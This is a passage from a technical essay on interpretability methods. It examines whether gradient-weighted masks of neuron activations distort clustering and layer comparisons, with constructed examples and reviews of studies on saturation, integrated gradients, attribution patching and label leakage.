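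One weakness of absolute gradients is that averaging them does not cancel random fluctuations. If a neuron's gradient fluctuates randomly between −0.1 and 0.1, its signed average is near 0, but its absolute average can be as high as 0.1, however many inputs the group contains. I still think absolute values are the better choice for a mask meant to mark influence in either direction, because keeping a few weakly relevant neurons does less harm than losing an important one.

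### Averaging before multiplying

Multiplying separate averages, as Krug does, can give a different result from averaging the products for individual inputs. The gap between the two results has an exact size:

average of (gradient × activation) = average gradient × average activation + covariance

The covariance of the activation and the gradient is the average product of their deviations from their own averages. It is positive when the gradient tends to be large for inputs where the activation is large, and negative when the gradient tends to be large where the activation is small. Subtracting a baseline from the activations doesn't change the covariance.

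An example with two constructed neurons shows what masking loses. Each neuron has an activation of 10 for half of a group and 0 for the other half. The first feeds a neuron in the next layer that outputs the activation minus 5, and the second feeds one that outputs 5 minus the activation. Both outputs are set to zero if negative. The target is the sum of these two outputs.

The first neuron has a gradient of 1 when its activation is 10 and a gradient of 0 when it is inactive. The second has a gradient of 0 when its activation is 10 and −1 when it is inactive. Both have an average activation of 5 and an average absolute gradient of 0.5, so any mask made from these averages gives both the same weight. Before rescaling, the product of the averages is 2.5 for each. But if we multiply absolute gradient and activation for each input first, the average is 5 for the first neuron and 0 for the second.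 The covariance between absolute gradient and activation is therefore 2.5 for the first neuron and −2.5 for the second.

The covariance is zero if either the activation or the gradient is the same for every input in the group, and it can grow as inputs become more varied. Krug recommends groups with little internal variation for a different reason: averages describe mixed groups badly. In her data, for example, the input-layer profile for the letter "a" mainly reflects the vowel of "cat", its most common pronunciation. Her advice applies equally to the mask, because a letter with several pronunciations, or a phoneme with several spellings, combines inputs that may use the same neuron in different ways. Separate averages don't preserve which activations occurred with which gradients.

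## Does a small gradient mean that an activation is irrelevant?

A mask can mislead even when the scaling and averaging are correct, because gradients describe only the effect of slight changes. An activation is irrelevant only if removing it would leave the prediction unchanged. Removing it means setting it to zero or replacing it with another value, such as its average or its value for a different input.

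In nonlinear networks, activation times gradient is only a first-order Taylor approximation of the effect of setting an activation to zero. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) explains this for inputs. The approximation assumes that the slope at the current value stays the same all the way to zero, so it can be far off if the slope changes.

### Saturation and redundancy

Suppose a neuron's activation *x* affects the output through the function *f* = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. At *x* = 2 the output is 1. Slightly raising or lowering *x* leaves it at 1, so the gradient is 0, and so is activation times gradient. But setting *x* to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0.

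This is called saturation, where the output has stopped responding to an activation it depends on. The function comes from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which uses it to show that gradients violate a requirement called sensitivity. Sensitivity requires that if an input differs from a baseline in one feature and the prediction differs too, that feature gets a non-zero attribution.

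Whether a zero weight is wrong here depends on what replaces the activation. Profiles measure deviations from an average, so the natural test for a masked profile is to move the activation back to that average. If the average is 1.5, the output stays at 1 and the zero weight is right. If the average is 0.2, the output falls to 0.2, so the mask has removed a deviation that had a large effect on the output.

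When neurons are redundant, each can have a gradient of 0 even though the output depends on them together. Suppose the output is min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂) and both activations are 1. The sum is 2, so the output is capped at 1 and both gradients are 0. Setting either activation to 0 leaves the output at 1, as its gradient correctly predicts, but setting both to 0 takes the output to 0. A mask shrinks all low-gradient activations at once, so it can delete both neurons, and testing them one at a time would not reveal the problem.

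An inactive neuron can also hide the influence of the layer below it. In an example from *Not Just a Black Box*, two inputs feed a ReLU neuron whose activation is 2 for a reference input. When both inputs are −1, the neuron is inactive and the output falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The inputs caused this drop, but their gradients are 0 because no gradient passes back through an inactive ReLU. The gradient for the inactive neuron can be nonzero, so a mask could keep that neuron but delete the activations in the layer below that switched it off.

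### How common is saturation?

*Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) tested for saturation in Inception, a 22-layer network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The test multiplied all pixel values in thirty photographs by a factor that rose from 0 (a black image) to 1 (the original). The probability of the top class levelled off for every photograph, and for most at a factor of about 0.2. The logits levelled off as well, so the effect was not due to softmax alone, which cannot give a probability above 1.

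The activations in intermediate layers also stopped changing much as the images grew brighter. This is only indirect evidence about masks, because it shows how hidden activations respond to pixels, while a mask depends on how the output responds to hidden activations. If most of the flattening happens in the lower layers, gradients for hidden neurons could be less affected than gradients for pixels.

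Pixels with large gradients can lie in parts of an image that the prediction doesn't need. Inception recognised a reflex camera in one photograph with a probability of 99.4%, but most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. When Sundararajan and colleagues blacked out those areas, the probability rose to 99.7%.

They also found saturation in a language model. Given the words "the shareholders claimed more", the model predicted "than" with a probability of 0.53. The gradient for "more" was −0.0009, smaller in size than the 0.0054 for "claimed", although "more" is the obvious reason to expect "than".

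Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that the gradients of important features become small only after the network has learned those features well, when its inputs lie far from the boundary between classes. If so, a mask would be least reliable for the network's most confident predictions.

### Removing hidden units

Lo and Ding reported an early removal experiment on hidden units in *Understanding Deep Networks with Gradients* (2015). Their network recognised 15 people in photographs with an error rate of 4.88%, and its three convolutional layers had 23 feature maps in total. For each of five people, they averaged the gradient of the correct output over that person's images and ranked the maps by the result. Then they set maps to zero one after another and measured the errors.

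Removing the ten maps with the largest gradients made the network fail almost completely, while removing the ten with the smallest gradients left the error rate below 25%. The ranking was clearly informative, but the low-gradient maps still affected the predictions. An error rate approaching 25% would be about five times that of the intact network. For one person, errors rose sharply once the seven maps with the smallest gradients were removed, then fell again after two more removals.

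Gradient sizes varied widely between people. The largest gradient for one person was 0.002, while the smallest for another was 0.032, sixteen times as large. Removing the top ten maps ruined the network for both. A small absolute gradient therefore meant little, and the useful information was in the ranking within each person. This supports rescaling gradients separately for each group, as Krug does, even though rescaling can introduce distortions.

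Lo and Ding report no comparison with maps ranked by activation, which would show how much the gradients add. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, made such a comparison in Gemma 2 9B, a language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a large set of values called latents, only a few of which are active at a time. They chose questions that the model answered correctly, set some latents to zero, and counted how many answers stayed exactly right:

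| Latents set to zero | Ranked by activation | Ranked by activation times gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| Top 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| Top 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% |
| Bottom 10 | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| Bottom 30 | 98.5% | 98.1% |

Gradients helped greatly in finding the latents that mattered but not in finding harmless ones, because the lowest-ranked latents were nearly harmless in both rankings. The test also left out the latents where saturation would show. Shu and colleagues ranked only latents with a positive estimated influence, so a latent with a gradient of 0 never entered the bottom group.

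In other networks, masking weak activations can change predictions. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) divided the non-zero activations of neurons in a scene-recognition network into five bands by strength and masked one band at a time. Masking the weakest band changed 9.7% of predictions, and masking each of the other four changed between 11.6% and 13.8%. This shows that many weak activations can matter together, but it doesn't test a gradient mask, because the bands depend on the size of the activations.

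### Do input gradients mark the right pixels?

Research on input gradients has gone further, because researchers can know in advance which pixels of an image matter. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, ranked the pixels of each image by the size of their gradients. They made one data set that kept only the top-ranked pixels and another that kept only the bottom-ranked pixels, then trained a new network on each. Their measure, DiffROAR, is the first network's accuracy minus the second's. Retraining matters because a network that has never seen images with missing pixels might fail on them for that reason alone.

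For a simple network trained on photographs of house numbers, the top-ranked pixels were more useful, as expected. On Fashion MNIST, a collection of clothing images, the ranking did no better than chance for most proportions of pixels. For the deeper ResNet networks on two collections of everyday photographs, pixels with small gradients were more informative than those with large ones whenever the new networks saw less than 40% of the pixels.

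The researchers also built a data set called BlockMNIST, in which each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top or bottom half, chosen at random, and a meaningless square pattern in the other half. Networks learned the task almost perfectly, and blanking out the pattern changed hardly any predictions, yet the gradients were large in both halves. When the digit was always at the top, the gradients were large only in the top half.

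The gradients for one image also mark places where other images have their digit, which Shah and colleagues call feature leakage. They prove that it occurs in an idealised network with one very wide hidden layer, where the gradients are equally large at every position that could hold the signal and zero everywhere else. A mask built from these gradients would keep too much, but it would delete only irrelevant positions. The ResNet results are more worrying for masking because they suggest that useful pixels can have small gradients.

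Both findings concern pixels. DiffROAR also measures what a new network can learn from those pixels, which may include information the original network ignored. The results also depend heavily on how the network was trained. Networks trained to withstand small input changes designed to mislead them had positive DiffROAR scores throughout, and on BlockMNIST their gradients marked only the digit.

### Small changes and large ones

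In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence for weighting distances. They added random changes of various sizes to hidden activations in the language model GPT-2 and recorded how much its loss changed, a measure of how well it predicts the next word. The Euclidean distance between the old and new activations correlated only weakly with the effect on loss, which varied by up to three orders of magnitude depending on the direction of the change. Multiplying each entry of the change by its gradient and summing the products predicted the effect better than distance did, especially in later layers and for small changes.

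Random changes are a poor model of the difference between two speech sounds. Olmo and colleagues also compared gradients in random directions with gradients along the difference between two real activation patterns. From layer 3 onwards, the loss was clearly more sensitive to changes along the real differences, the kind that a comparison of groups measures.

The study's implications for masked profiles are limited for two reasons. First, positive and negative contributions can cancel in its weighted measure, as they do in the network's output, but not in a Euclidean distance, which squares every difference. Second, the advantage was greatest for small changes, and removing an activation or exchanging a vowel's profile for a consonant's may be a large change.

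Researchers who study language models often use activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value from a different prompt and measures the effect on the output. Doing this for every component takes a lot of compute, so many use attribution patching instead, which estimates the effect by multiplying the difference between the two activations by the gradient. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, found two kinds of failure in which this estimate misses components that matter. Attribution patching still did better than every other fast method they tested.

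More recent assessments differ. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) relies on the shortcut because it scored highly on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a standard test for such methods. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the shortcut with real patching in π0.5, a model that controls robots, and found a correlation of only 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. For most types of change, the shortcut worked reasonably well in early layers but increasingly underestimated effects in later ones. In GPT-2, gradients had done better in later layers, so researchers can't judge from depth alone when to trust them.

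*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes screening all components with the shortcut, computing a reliability score for each estimate, and correcting only the doubtful ones to account for how the gradient changes.

### Averaging gradients along a path

The most common remedy for saturation is to average the gradient over a series of points between a baseline and the actual value. Sundararajan and colleagues introduced this method in 2016 under the name integrated gradients. For a straight path from a baseline *b* to *x*, the attribution is

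(*x* − *b*) × average gradient between *b* and *x*

In the saturation example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. This equals the drop in the output when the neuron is removed. With several neurons, the attributions add up to the difference between the output at the actual values and the output at the baseline.

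Redundancy is harder. The table compares the redundant pair with a constructed pair in which both neurons are necessary, because the output is max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1). All activations are 1 and the baseline is 0:

| | Either neuron is enough | Both neurons are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of each neuron | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradient of each neuron | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Drop after removing one | 0 | 1 |
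| Drop after removing both | 1 | 1 |

Integrated gradients detect the redundant pair, but they can't distinguish it from a pair in which both neurons are necessary. Sundararajan and colleagues list this inability to represent interactions as a limitation of their method, and it applies to any method that gives each neuron a single number.

In the language-model example, "more" received an integrated gradient of 0.66 instead of a slightly negative gradient. In 82 of 100 photographs where people had drawn boxes around the objects, integrated gradients put a larger share of the attribution inside the boxes than plain gradients did. Blacking out the pixels ranked highest by integrated gradients also lowered the class score more than blacking out those ranked highest by plain gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues caution that the altered images look unnatural, which might itself lower the score.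 Shah and colleagues note that methods designed to reduce saturation, including integrated gradients, have done worse than plain gradients on several sanity checks. The explanations from these methods stayed much the same after researchers randomised the network or its training labels.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) presents DeepLIFT, another way to avoid zero gradients. DeepLIFT compares each activation with its value for a reference input and passes these differences back through the network. Sundararajan and colleagues object that it can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function.

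Path averaging has since become standard for language models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses a version that averages gradients along a line between two prompts and multiplies the result by the difference in activation. *Beyond Patching* (2026) gives saturation as the reason for this version, since a gradient at a single point underestimates the effect of patching where the function is locally flat.

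A masked profile could also use path-averaged gradients, with the data-set average as the baseline. In the saturation example, this would correct the neuron's weight from 0 to a positive value when the average is 0.2, and would rightly leave it at 0 when the average is 1.5.

### Learning a mask from interventions

A mask can also come from direct experiments on the network. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, train one in four steps that they repeat many times:

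1. Give every component a score, initially 0, and draw a random number *k* of components to keep.
2. Convert the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to *k*.
3. Run the network with each component's activation mixed with its value from another prompt. The lower the weight, the more of the other value goes in.
4. Measure how far the output has moved from the original answer, and adjust the scores to reduce the damage.

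Unlike Krug's mask, this mask changes what the network computes. It also alters many components at once, so damage that appears only when two redundant components are removed together can show up during training.

In September 2026 the method led the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark with an average score of 5.6, ahead of 1.95 for the runner-up. The score summarises how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains as more components are kept. It has no upper limit, because a partial network can favour the right answer more strongly than the whole one, so the method isn't necessarily almost three times as accurate as the runner-up. Arora and colleagues criticise the score for giving too little weight to small sets of components. On their own measure, which rewards small sets, integrated gradients came close to their method and beat it in some settings.

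Arora and colleagues prove that after a single basic training step, the learned scores are on average equivalent to a form of integrated gradients. Further training corrects the scores according to how the interventions change the output.

Even with a learned score, a low value doesn't prove that a neuron has no role, because the neuron may be redundant. Suppose a network has the redundant pair from above and a third neuron that does nothing. Once one member of the pair is included, adding the other improves the output no more than adding the useless neuron, so a ranking that puts the second member last is as good as one that puts it second.

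Arora and colleagues also compared their rankings with those of other methods. The weaker gradient methods disagreed with theirs about MLP blocks, which are ordinary layers of neurons, but not about attention heads, which pass information between words. Direct interventions and a version of integrated gradients that samples random points on the path both gave rankings similar to theirs. Krug and Stober's speech recogniser has no attention heads, so it is probably more like the MLP blocks, and its masks use gradients at a single point.

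## Can gradient weighting produce clusters that the activations lack?

Yes, gradient weighting can produce clusters that the activations lack. Each gradient is computed for a target, and researchers usually use the class that the network predicts for each input. The weights then depend on the predicted class, so inputs with the same prediction can form a cluster in the weighted activations even if they don't in the original activations. This can happen even in a network without saturation, where every gradient describes an activation's effect exactly.

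### How the target enters the weights

The effect is easiest to see in a classifier's last hidden layer, where each logit is normally a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. The gradient of a class's logit there consists of that class's weights and is the same for every input, as in the constructed network with three neurons. If the target is always the predicted class, each class has one fixed gradient, and clustering the gradients sorts the inputs by prediction. This would work equally well in an untrained network with random weights.

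Multiplying the gradient by the activations makes the result depend on the input again, but it still depends on the class. In a constructed example, class 1 has the weights (1, 0) and class 2 has (0, 1). Two inputs both have the activations (2, 2), so the distance between their activations is 0. Weighting one for class 1 and the other for class 2 gives (2, 0) and (0, 2), which are 2.83 apart. All of this distance comes from the mask term in the two-term identity from the discussion of masks.

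Identical activations always lead to the same prediction (here the logits are tied), so these two targets must have come from somewhere else, such as the true labels. But predicted classes can produce the same effect when the activations differ only slightly. Inputs with activations (2.01, 2) and (2, 2.01) are 0.014 apart and have different predictions. After weighting, they are 2.84 apart, about 200 times as far.

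A row of six evenly spaced inputs shows how clusters form:

| Activations | Predicted class | Activation times gradient |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 6) | 2 | (0, 6) |
| (2, 5) | 2 | (0, 5) |
| (3, 4) | 2 | (0, 4) |
| (4, 3) | 1 | (4, 0) |
| (5, 2) | 1 | (5, 0) |
| (6, 1) | 1 | (6, 0) |

Before weighting, all neighbours in the row are 1.41 apart. After weighting, neighbours with the same prediction are 1 apart, while the third and fourth inputs are 5.66 apart. The silhouette score for the two classes rises from 0.51 to 0.81. The gap reflects a real switch in the network's prediction between the third and fourth inputs. But the activations change gradually, so it would be wrong to take the clusters as a description of the layer.

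In earlier layers, the gradient also depends on the input. If all the later neurons use ReLU, the gradient depends on the target and on which of those neurons are active. Two inputs that share both have the same gradient, even if their activations are very different. I expect the target to matter less in layers further from the output, which have more neurons after them, but it can still matter a lot.

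*Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes* (2019) has some evidence on this, although its gradients are for the network's weights, not its activations. Measured by cosine similarity, gradients of the same logit were similar even for inputs from different classes, and only slightly more similar for inputs from that logit's class. Gradients of different logits were nearly at right angles. Both patterns were present before training. Part of the separation between logits is built in, because each logit has its own weights in the last layer and the gradients of two logits can't overlap there. Still, the choice of logit affected how similar the gradients were far more than the class of the input did.

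The distance between gradient clusters is also partly arbitrary. Softmax uses only the differences between logits, so adding the same function to every logit changes no probability. But it can change the gradients of the logits arbitrarily, as *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out for input gradients. In the constructed example, adding three times the sum of the two activations to both logits changes the class weights to (4, 3) and (3, 4). This raises their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.96 without changing the network's predictions or confidence. Using the difference between two logits as the target avoids this, because the added function cancels.

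### Does subtracting the average help?

It helps with activations that all groups share, as the earlier discussion of baselines explained, but not with those that only some groups share.

Suppose groups A and B both have average activations of (2, 2), or negligibly different ones, but A has weights (1, 0) and B has weights (0, 1). If a third group is at (0.5, 0.5), the average of the three groups is (1.5, 1.5). Subtracting it gives A and B the same profile, (0.5, 0.5), and weighting then puts them 0.71 apart. With 28 groups like the third, the average drops to (0.6, 0.6), the shared profile rises to (1.4, 1.4), and the distance grows to 1.98. Without the subtraction, the distance would be 2.83.

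Vowels in a speech recogniser may well behave like A and B, since they probably share many activations that consonants lack. Masking would then separate two vowels that usually lead to different letters, even if their activations in the layer barely differed.

### True labels and predicted labels

Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, call this kind of problem label leakage. They study explanations that keep only the highest-scoring features of an input. When a method computes its scores for the true class, features that count against that class score low, and the explanation leaves them out. The remaining features can then predict the true class better than the complete input does. In a hypothetical example, a patient's discharge summary implies a 55% chance of returning to hospital. Dropping "denies" from "denies chest pain" could raise the apparent chance to 80%.

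Jethani and colleagues tested seven methods that depend on a class, including Grad-CAM, on heart recordings, retinal photographs and discharge summaries. With true labels as targets, many of the methods produced subsets of features that predicted better than the full set. Errors in the model that made these predictions could have caused some of the improvement. To estimate how much, they ran methods that can't leak the label on average, and found a smaller improvement over the full set.

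Predicted labels are less of a problem. The network computes its prediction from the input, so using the prediction as a target adds no information. Jethani and colleagues prove that explanations that use the prediction as a target can't beat the full input on average, but that they can make the predicted class look more likely than it is for particular inputs.

Gradient weighting can create clusters without adding information. A layer's activations and the rest of the network together determine the prediction, so weighting for the predicted class adds no information beyond what they already contain. But it can change the distances between inputs enough to form clusters, as the example of the six evenly spaced inputs shows.

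Jethani and colleagues note that such methods remain useful for finding what raises or lowers the probability of one class, in which case the target should be the same class for every input. In the last hidden layer, a fixed target gives all inputs the same weights. Like a shared mask, these weights can still rearrange clusters, but they can't separate identical activations.

### Gradients of animal pictures

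The 2025 blog post *Gradient Similarity in Cnns A New Perspective on Class Concept Representation* reports that gradients capture classes better than activations do. The experiment used five pretrained ResNets of different depths and pictures of ten kinds of animal. The pictures came from an image generator, so the networks could not have seen them in training. The data recorded for each picture were the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, the predicted probabilities of all classes, and the gradient of the highest class score with respect to that layer.

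Pictures of the same animal had more similar gradients than feature maps. The average cosine similarity was between 0.83 and 0.97 for gradients, depending on the network, and between 0.81 and 0.84 for feature maps. The authors then clustered all the pictures and compared the clusters with the animals using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. These are the results for k-means, a standard clustering method:

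| Network | Gradients | Feature maps | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.53 |

A second clustering method gave almost the same result, so the finding does not depend on one network or one algorithm. However, label leakage could explain most of it. A ResNet averages each of its final feature maps over all positions and passes the averages to a linear layer. Selvaraju and colleagues show that in such networks, the Grad-CAM weights for a class match its weights in the linear layer, up to a constant factor that cosine similarity ignores. All images with the same predicted class would then have the same gradient weights.

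The similarities are below 1 probably because some pictures of an animal get a different prediction from the rest. If 91% of them shared one predicted class and each of the others got its own class with unrelated weights, the average similarity over all pairs would be about 0.91², or 0.83, the lowest value in the study. The gradients may also have varied because they were taken directly at the last convolution. In a ResNet, an addition and a ReLU follow that convolution, so gradients taken there depend somewhat on the picture.

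The poor clustering of the predicted probabilities doesn't rule out leakage. The probabilities contain the predicted class, but they also contain the network's confidence, which the gradient of a single logit largely leaves out. For example, if three pictures have probabilities of (0.9, 0.1), (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55), the first two have the same predicted class, but the second is 0.49 from the first and only 0.14 from the third. A proper control would replace the probabilities with a 1 for the predicted class and a 0 for every other class. If these labels clustered as well as the gradients, the gradients would have added nothing. The blog post doesn't report this control.

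The heat maps also fit the leakage explanation. ResNet-50 had the most similar gradients of the five networks but the least similar Grad-CAM maps, with an average correlation of 0.39 between pictures of the same animal. The maps combine the gradients with the activations, so they vary with the picture even when the gradients don't. They also vary because the animals are in different places in different pictures, so the low correlation is only weak evidence of leakage.

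Two points give some support to the paper's interpretation, but both concern the network's final step. They don't show that gradients reveal features shared by all pictures of an animal in the layer below, where the activations themselves scored 0.41. First, leakage of the predicted class can produce clusters that match the animals only if the network labels the pictures consistently, so a score of 1.00 suggests that ResNet-50 distinguished all ten animals. Second, the network learned the weights of each class, and similar animals may have similar weights.

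### Grouping photographs by what a classifier looks at

*AttributionScanner* (Xuan, Ono and colleagues, 2024) weights activations to find groups of photographs in which a classifier relies on the wrong thing, such as the background. For each photograph, it computes a Grad-CAM heat map for the predicted class, scales the map to sum to 1, and uses it as the weights when averaging the activations over all positions.

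A heat map weights positions but doesn't change the balance between neurons at each position, which limits what leakage can do. Suppose a photograph has two positions with activations (4, 0) and (0, 4). The plain average is (2, 2). With the class weights from before, the heat map for class 1 selects the first position and gives (4, 0), while the map for class 2 gives (0, 4). So the target can still separate identical activations. But if both positions had activations of (2, 2), the result would be (2, 2) for either class, because a heat map can only select from what is in the photograph. A gradient mask can make even two uniform photographs like this look different.

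Xuan and colleagues compared the weighted averages with plain features by looking at each photograph's ten nearest neighbours in a two-dimensional projection. They scored the neighbours in two ways. One score was the cosine similarity of the original, unweighted features, which was 0.90 in the weighted space and about as high in the plain one. The other was the similarity of the heat maps, which was 1.07 in the weighted space and considerably lower in the plain one. (This score is 1 divided by a distance, so it can exceed 1.)

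The first score is a useful control, because it suggests that the weighting did not put photographs with very different features next to each other. The second is close to circular, because the method matched photographs partly by their heat maps, so neighbours were likely to have similar ones. It confirms that the method works as designed, but it doesn't show that the resulting groups are meaningful.

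Two case studies with planted or suspected faults provide better evidence. In one, a network learned to tell waterbirds from landbirds using photographs in which 95% of each kind appeared against the matching background. Machine-learning experts using the tool found groups where the network relied on water or land instead of the bird. In the other, a network that judged whether people had grey hair relied on mouths, eyes or backgrounds in some groups.

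Leakage of the predicted class can't explain these findings by itself. Both networks choose between two classes, so the target could separate the photographs into at most two groups, while the tool divided them into 46 groups for the birds and 50 for the hair. Xuan and colleagues chose the number of groups, but differences between groups with the same prediction must still come from the photographs.

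Xuan and colleagues also retrained both networks after adding noise to the misleading regions in the suspicious groups. Accuracy on the birds rose from 85.7% to 89.6% when they used only the groups that experts had marked, and to 90.4% when software extended the marks to similar groups. Accuracy on hair colour rose only from 98.03% to 98.08% at best, although the network relied more on the relevant regions. These gains are good evidence that the groups were useful, but they don't show that the weighting was necessary, because Xuan and colleagues report no retraining with groups found from plain features.

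### Choosing neurons by their gradients

Choosing neurons by their gradients and then examining only those neurons' activations can also be misleading. The activations are unchanged, but the chosen neurons may differ from the rest because of how they were chosen.

An exploratory experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, illustrates this. It started from two prompts that ask for the capital of the state containing Dallas and of the state containing San Francisco. As in attribution patching, the researcher ranked neurons by the difference in their activation between the two prompts times a gradient, here the gradient of the logit for "Sacramento" minus the logit for "Austin". The top-ranked neurons seemed to have more structured activations than others. Their highest activation in a prompt averaged 7.95 standard deviations in size, compared with 4.13 for all 239,616 neurons.

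Class labels do not leak into this result, because the target was the same for every neuron. But selecting neurons by the product of difference and gradient could produce the same result even if gradients were unrelated to structure. For example, there could be four equally common kinds of neuron, with differences of 1 or 5 and gradients of 1 or 5 in every combination. The products are 1, 5, 5 and 25, so the top quarter all have a difference of 5, while the average difference is 3. If neurons with large differences also tend to have sharp peaks, as they did in Gemma (correlation 0.39), the selected neurons will have sharper peaks than average.

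The average may also depend on a few extreme neurons, since the standard deviation among the selected neurons was 11.62, larger than the average. By one measure, the selected neurons were less selective than neurons in general, because they were active above a threshold on 12.1% of words and word parts, compared with 9.5%.

The experiment included controls, but they tested whether the neurons influence the output. In a related test, the model repeated a question about picking a lock instead of answering it. Copying the activations of the top 100 neurons from a prompt that the model did answer moved the relevant logit difference by 11.06, while copying random neurons moved it by 0.05. Copying to the wrong position moved it by 0.75, and reversing the sign of the changes reversed the effect. This is fairly strong evidence that the method finds influential neurons, although random neurons' activations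 usually differ little between prompts, so copying them changes little.

We don't yet know whether influential neurons are also easier to interpret. A direct test would compare them with neurons that have equally large differences but small gradients, on prompts that were not used to select the neurons.

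## Can masked profiles be compared between layers?

Masked profiles cannot be compared directly between layers, because gradients, masks and distances all change with depth, even between layers that encode the same information. Krug and Stober plotted silhouette scores layer by layer to find where a speech recogniser represents phonemes, but reading the plot this way requires a score of 0.2 to mean the same thing in every layer.

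### One number per group in the output layer

The effect is most extreme in the output layer, where the activations are the logits. The target is the predicted class's logit, so the gradient is 1 for that logit and 0 for all others.

If all inputs in a group have the same predicted class *c*, the average gradients are also 1 and 0, and min-max scaling doesn't change them. The masked profile then keeps a single number, *p*_c, which is the group's profile entry for its own class. A group with the predicted class *d* keeps *p*_d in a different position, so the distance between the two groups is

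√(*p*_c² + *p*_d²)

This follows from the mask formula in Krug's thesis, and it makes no difference whether the gradients are signed or absolute.

The mask removes everything the layer encodes about which classes resemble each other. Here are constructed profiles for four letters from a larger alphabet:

| Group | Logit "p" | Logit "b" | Logit "s" | Logit "z" | Left after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
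| "p" | 4 | 3 | −3 | −3 | 4 |
| "b" | 3 | 8 | −3 | −3 | 8 |
| "s" | −3 | −3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| "z" | −3 | −3 | 4 | 9 | 9 |

Without the mask, "p" is closer to "b" (a distance of 5.1) than to "s" (14.1), as we'd expect from their sounds. With the mask, "p" is closer to "s" (6.4) than to "b" (8.9). The letters "p" and "s" are now the closest pair only because they have the two smallest numbers.

Complete linkage always builds the same kind of tree from such profiles. It first merges the two groups with the smallest numbers (ignoring signs), then adds the other groups one at a time, from the smallest number to the largest. Wherever we cut the tree, at most one cluster has more than one member. If all groups have the same number, all distances are equal, so masking the logits would bring back the problem that softmax probabilities caused in the 2018 study.

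The speech studies may have left out the mask in the output layer, though their descriptions don't mention this. Krug and Stober describe gradients for every layer and make no exception for the output. *Analyzing and Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition* mentions only one special step for the output layer, the use of logits. But its results don't fit a masked output layer. The letters were grouped by prediction, so masking should produce at most one cluster with several letters. The paper reports two, one with all the vowel letters and one with letters typical of hissing sounds. The actual computation therefore probably differed from the description.

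The same clustering put "p" far from "b" and "t" far from "d", which the researchers had not expected. They suggest that distances in the output layer reflect how certain the network is of each letter. With the mask, distances would reflect almost nothing but that certainty, because *p*_c only measures how far a letter's winning logit is above that logit's average.

The profile of a phoneme group would keep more than one number. Suppose the network writes a phoneme as "c" in 60% of snippets, as "k" in 30% and as "s" in 10%. The average gradients are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the mask weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.17. Comparing letters with phonemes in a masked output layer would then mean comparing profiles that have one number with profiles that have several.

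The target probably influences the mask less in earlier layers, so silhouette scores can rise or fall near the output regardless of how the activations change.

### Effective width

Layers also differ in how many neurons a masked distance really depends on. If all groups share a mask with weights *m*, we can estimate this number as the effective width:

*n* = (sum of *m*²)² / (sum of *m*⁴)

If *k* neurons have a weight of 1 and the rest have a weight of 0, *n* is exactly *k*. In a layer of 1,000 neurons where ten have a weight of 1 and 990 have a weight of 0.01, the sum of *m*² is 10.099 and the sum of *m*⁴ is just above 10. This makes *n* about 10.2, so the 990 weak neurons add only about 0.2. If each group has its own mask, each also has its own effective width. In a masked output layer, the effective width is 1 for every letter.

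The formula uses squares and fourth powers because it describes how much squared distances vary. Suppose the groups differ only at random, and their differences are independent and normally distributed with the same variance in every neuron. The squared distances then have a standard deviation of √(2/*n*) times their mean, where *n* is the effective width. This is 4.5% in a layer with an effective width of 1,000 and 45% in a layer with an effective width of 10. Neither layer contains real clusters. All groups look about equally far apart in the wide layer, but in the narrow one some pairs look much closer than others, and a clustering algorithm will merge those pairs first.

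Width can also hide real clusters. In a constructed example, one neuron separates two pairs of phonemes by 4 and doesn't distinguish the members of a pair. In every other neuron, any two phonemes differ at random, with an average squared difference of 0.5:

| Other neurons | Distance within a pair | Distance between pairs | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 22.4 | 22.7 | 0.02 |

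The neuron that separates the pairs is the same in both rows. A program that read only this neuron would separate them equally well in either layer.

This supports Krug and Stober's suspicion that the much larger number of neurons in layers 10 and 11 lowered those layers' scores. But they clustered masked profiles, so we can't tell from the number of neurons alone whether they were right. A layer with 2,048 neurons can have a smaller effective width than one with 256 if its mask is concentrated on a few neurons.

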